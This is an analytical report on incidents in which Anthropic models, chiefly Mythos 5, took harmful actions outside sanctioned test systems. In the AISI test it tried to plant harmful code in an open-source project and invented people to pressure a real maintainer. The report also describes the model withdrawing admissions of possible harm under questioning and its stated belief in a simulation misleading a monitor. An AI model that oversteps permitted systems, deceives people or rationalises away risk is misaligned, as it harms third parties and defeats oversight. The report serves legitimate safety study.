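Anthropic took the tool outputs that Mythos 5 had received, such as web pages and error messages, and showed each one on its own to a fresh copy of the model. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, Mythos 5 labelled 72% of the outputs as simulated and clearly labelled only three, about 1%, as real. It did not address the question for the other 27%. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise signs of a real system, but rarely did so during the run.

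The gap between 79% and 1% probably exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, whereas the original model had to raise it unprompted. The copies also saw the outputs without the prompt's claim that there was no internet. A model with a strong prior for simulation can reasonably discount one realistic web page, but discounting two hundred is much less reasonable. Even if the prior odds were 99 to 1 for simulation, seven independent signs that each favoured reality by two to one would make reality more likely. But the signs weren't fully independent, since one good replica of the internet could produce them all.

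The internal research model showed a smaller gap. Fresh copies judged 66% of the evidence from its investigation to be real, while the model's own reasoning treated 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous. The model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of Anthropic's reruns of the investigation, so the original conclusion was not due to chance.

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the software went online around action 1,400. The model received output from real systems throughout that period.

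Some answers changed for reasons unrelated to whether the internet was real. The share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the question included an assurance that the operators would not read the answer. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and claimed to be certain that its surroundings were simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate that the target was real from 5% to at most 2% without new evidence.

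Opus 4.7, by contrast, said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. But when Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover one. Its main mistake was about permission, so being better at telling simulation from reality would not have corrected it.

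Language models classified most of these answers, and Anthropic checked only some of the classifications by hand. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. Small changes in a question's wording also changed the answers.

### Rerunning the transcripts with different evidence

In its reruns, Anthropic edited a transcript at a chosen point, let the model continue, and had another model simulate the results of any further tool calls. This method doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. As with the edited images for robot policies, the aim is to change the cue while keeping the task the same.

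When Anthropic added stronger signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, roughly the same as when Anthropic added evidence of a simulation or no evidence at all. This is the strongest evidence against the July account, because the change in the model's stated view hardly affected what it did.

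Whether its target was real made some difference to Mythos 5. When Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the software by the original route, but in 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. These percentages could have come from as few as 20 reruns per condition, but even with that few, a drop from 90% to 40% is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction.

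Telling Opus 4.7 that access was not permitted made it less likely to act against the company, while evidence that the company was real made little difference. The model acted against the company in 69% of unmodified reruns and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered this to 23%, and nearly all of those actions only read information. A note from the operator prohibiting access lowered it to zero. The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per condition.

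The reruns also weakened a hopeful observation from July, that the most recent of the three models had stopped on its own. When restarted from the point where it recognised a real company, the internal model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the chances are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely.

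The evidence did affect the internal model, since it never backed off when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one. The model always backed off when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the setting was real, compared with 14% of the time after a neutral opening. This shows that the model would act properly if it concluded that the setting was real, but not that it would reach that conclusion unaided. Instructions that allowed the model to end a broken exercise without penalty also helped, and it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

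### Internal readings

Anthropic used two tools to compare Mythos 5's statements with its internal activations. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a paragraph of plain text. A template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually precede a given word.

The model's reasoning included an explicit statement that its surroundings were simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's text indicated that the surroundings were real, although the nearby reasoning contained no doubt that they were simulated. The template lens found activations associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing the setting as simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in matched text.

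These results are weak evidence of hidden doubt. The autoencoder can invent details, and a phrase such as "a real payment page" may describe how the page looks rather than what the model concluded about where it is. Running the tool on a simulated exercise would be a useful control. If it indicated reality in 19% of those cases too, we could learn little from the incident result.

The autoencoder also produced stable signs of rationalisation for 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the autoencoder may just have described the text. Anthropic considers the internal readings inconclusive on their own.

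A model's stated belief can affect other systems that read it, whether or not the belief is sincere. Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests that July, but it had deliberately enabled internet access. Willison quotes AISI's technical report, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two exercises. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. iTnews'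 *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model judged the code-hosting site to be probably real but treated the developers as part of the exercise.

In August, AISI was not sure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI by rerunning the incident from just before the model submitted its code. The model continued from a summary of earlier work, to which they added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

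After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. But with 16 edits, it still continued in every rerun. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly prohibited the attack, it continued in 3 of 25 reruns.

Anthropic's reruns of the same incident suggest that timing matters. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about harm to real people, inserted beforehand, reduced the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 started the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of reruns, or 5% when given explicit evidence that the developers were real. This may explain why a single early warning worked better than 16 later edits.

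Other models besides Mythos 5 had this problem. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic.

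The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The researchers suspect this was partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test, which generally led models to hold back. But models that attacked often concluded that the people involved were simulated. A single measure of evaluation awareness could combine these two beliefs, even though they seem to have opposite effects on behaviour.

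### Reproducing the behaviour in a simulation

Reruns start from a transcript in which a model has already made many choices. To observe behaviour from the beginning, Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

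If each model had 150 runs, the standard errors are at most about 4 percentage points, so the difference between Mythos 5 and the later models is not due to chance. But the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier, and the difference is not evidence of steady improvement.

The absolute rates poorly predict how models behave in deployment, because the language model that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions occur in practice. The models that said their surroundings were simulated were also right. In 76% of Mythos 5's severe runs, its reasoning seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people were bots or actors. The later models took severe actions only when they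 described the environment as a simulation.

A harmful-looking action may not predict harm elsewhere if the model correctly recognises that nobody can be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such actions as important evidence of misalignment, because models sometimes claim to be in a simulation when they are not. This seems right, since the claim excuses the action only if the model can reliably tell a simulation from the real world, and Mythos 5 could not.

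### Weighing the explanations

The false statement in the prompt clearly contributed, but it does not fully explain what happened. The models reacted to it differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real, and the early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated in its reasoning. In AISI's tests, where internet access was intentional, Mythos 5 still dismissed real people as part of the exercise.

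Training in simulation may have made the mistake more likely. Many of the models' training environments are simulated, and Anthropic suggests that a model may therefore assume it is in a simulation whenever it is uncertain. This tendency could explain how Mythos 5 interpreted ambiguous evidence, but not why its actions stayed the same when it wrote far more often that the target might be real.

The training records are inconclusive. In 0.14% of episodes late in training on one group of computer-use tasks, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Opus 5 did so more often, in 0.21% of episodes, yet it behaved much better in the simulated exercises.

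Biased reasoning in pursuit of the task fits more of the evidence. It would explain why fresh copies interpreted the same outputs differently, why Mythos 5 withdrew its admissions under questioning, and why its own recent activity influenced it more than reminders did. When Anthropic asked the internal model about this bias, it conceded the bias fully in 60% of its answers and at least partly in the rest, though the question was leading.

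Indifference to whether the setting was real explains only part of Mythos 5's behaviour. Its reasoning included five remarks that the next step would work in either case, but none came while it was considering a harmful action. An unambiguous statement that the host was real also stopped it from using the original route. It seems to have acted on evidence that the setting was real only when that evidence was unambiguous. The best explanation is therefore biased reasoning combined with a willingness to risk harm, with the prompt and perhaps the training making it easy to conclude that the setting was simulated. This explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model accepted that the company was real and failed to check whether it had permission.

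Anthropic looked for the origin of the bias in training and found no single root cause, but it has experimental evidence that leaving out one kind of task contributed. These tasks are impossible and reward a model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It later trained another version from the same intermediate checkpoint with more of these tasks, and tested both in 12 simulated scenarios. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the average score was 5.2 for the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

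Most of this analysis is a company's account of its own models. In September, the outside tester METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with the possibility of extension. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published findings on any of these incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is separate from this investigation and based only on the risk report.
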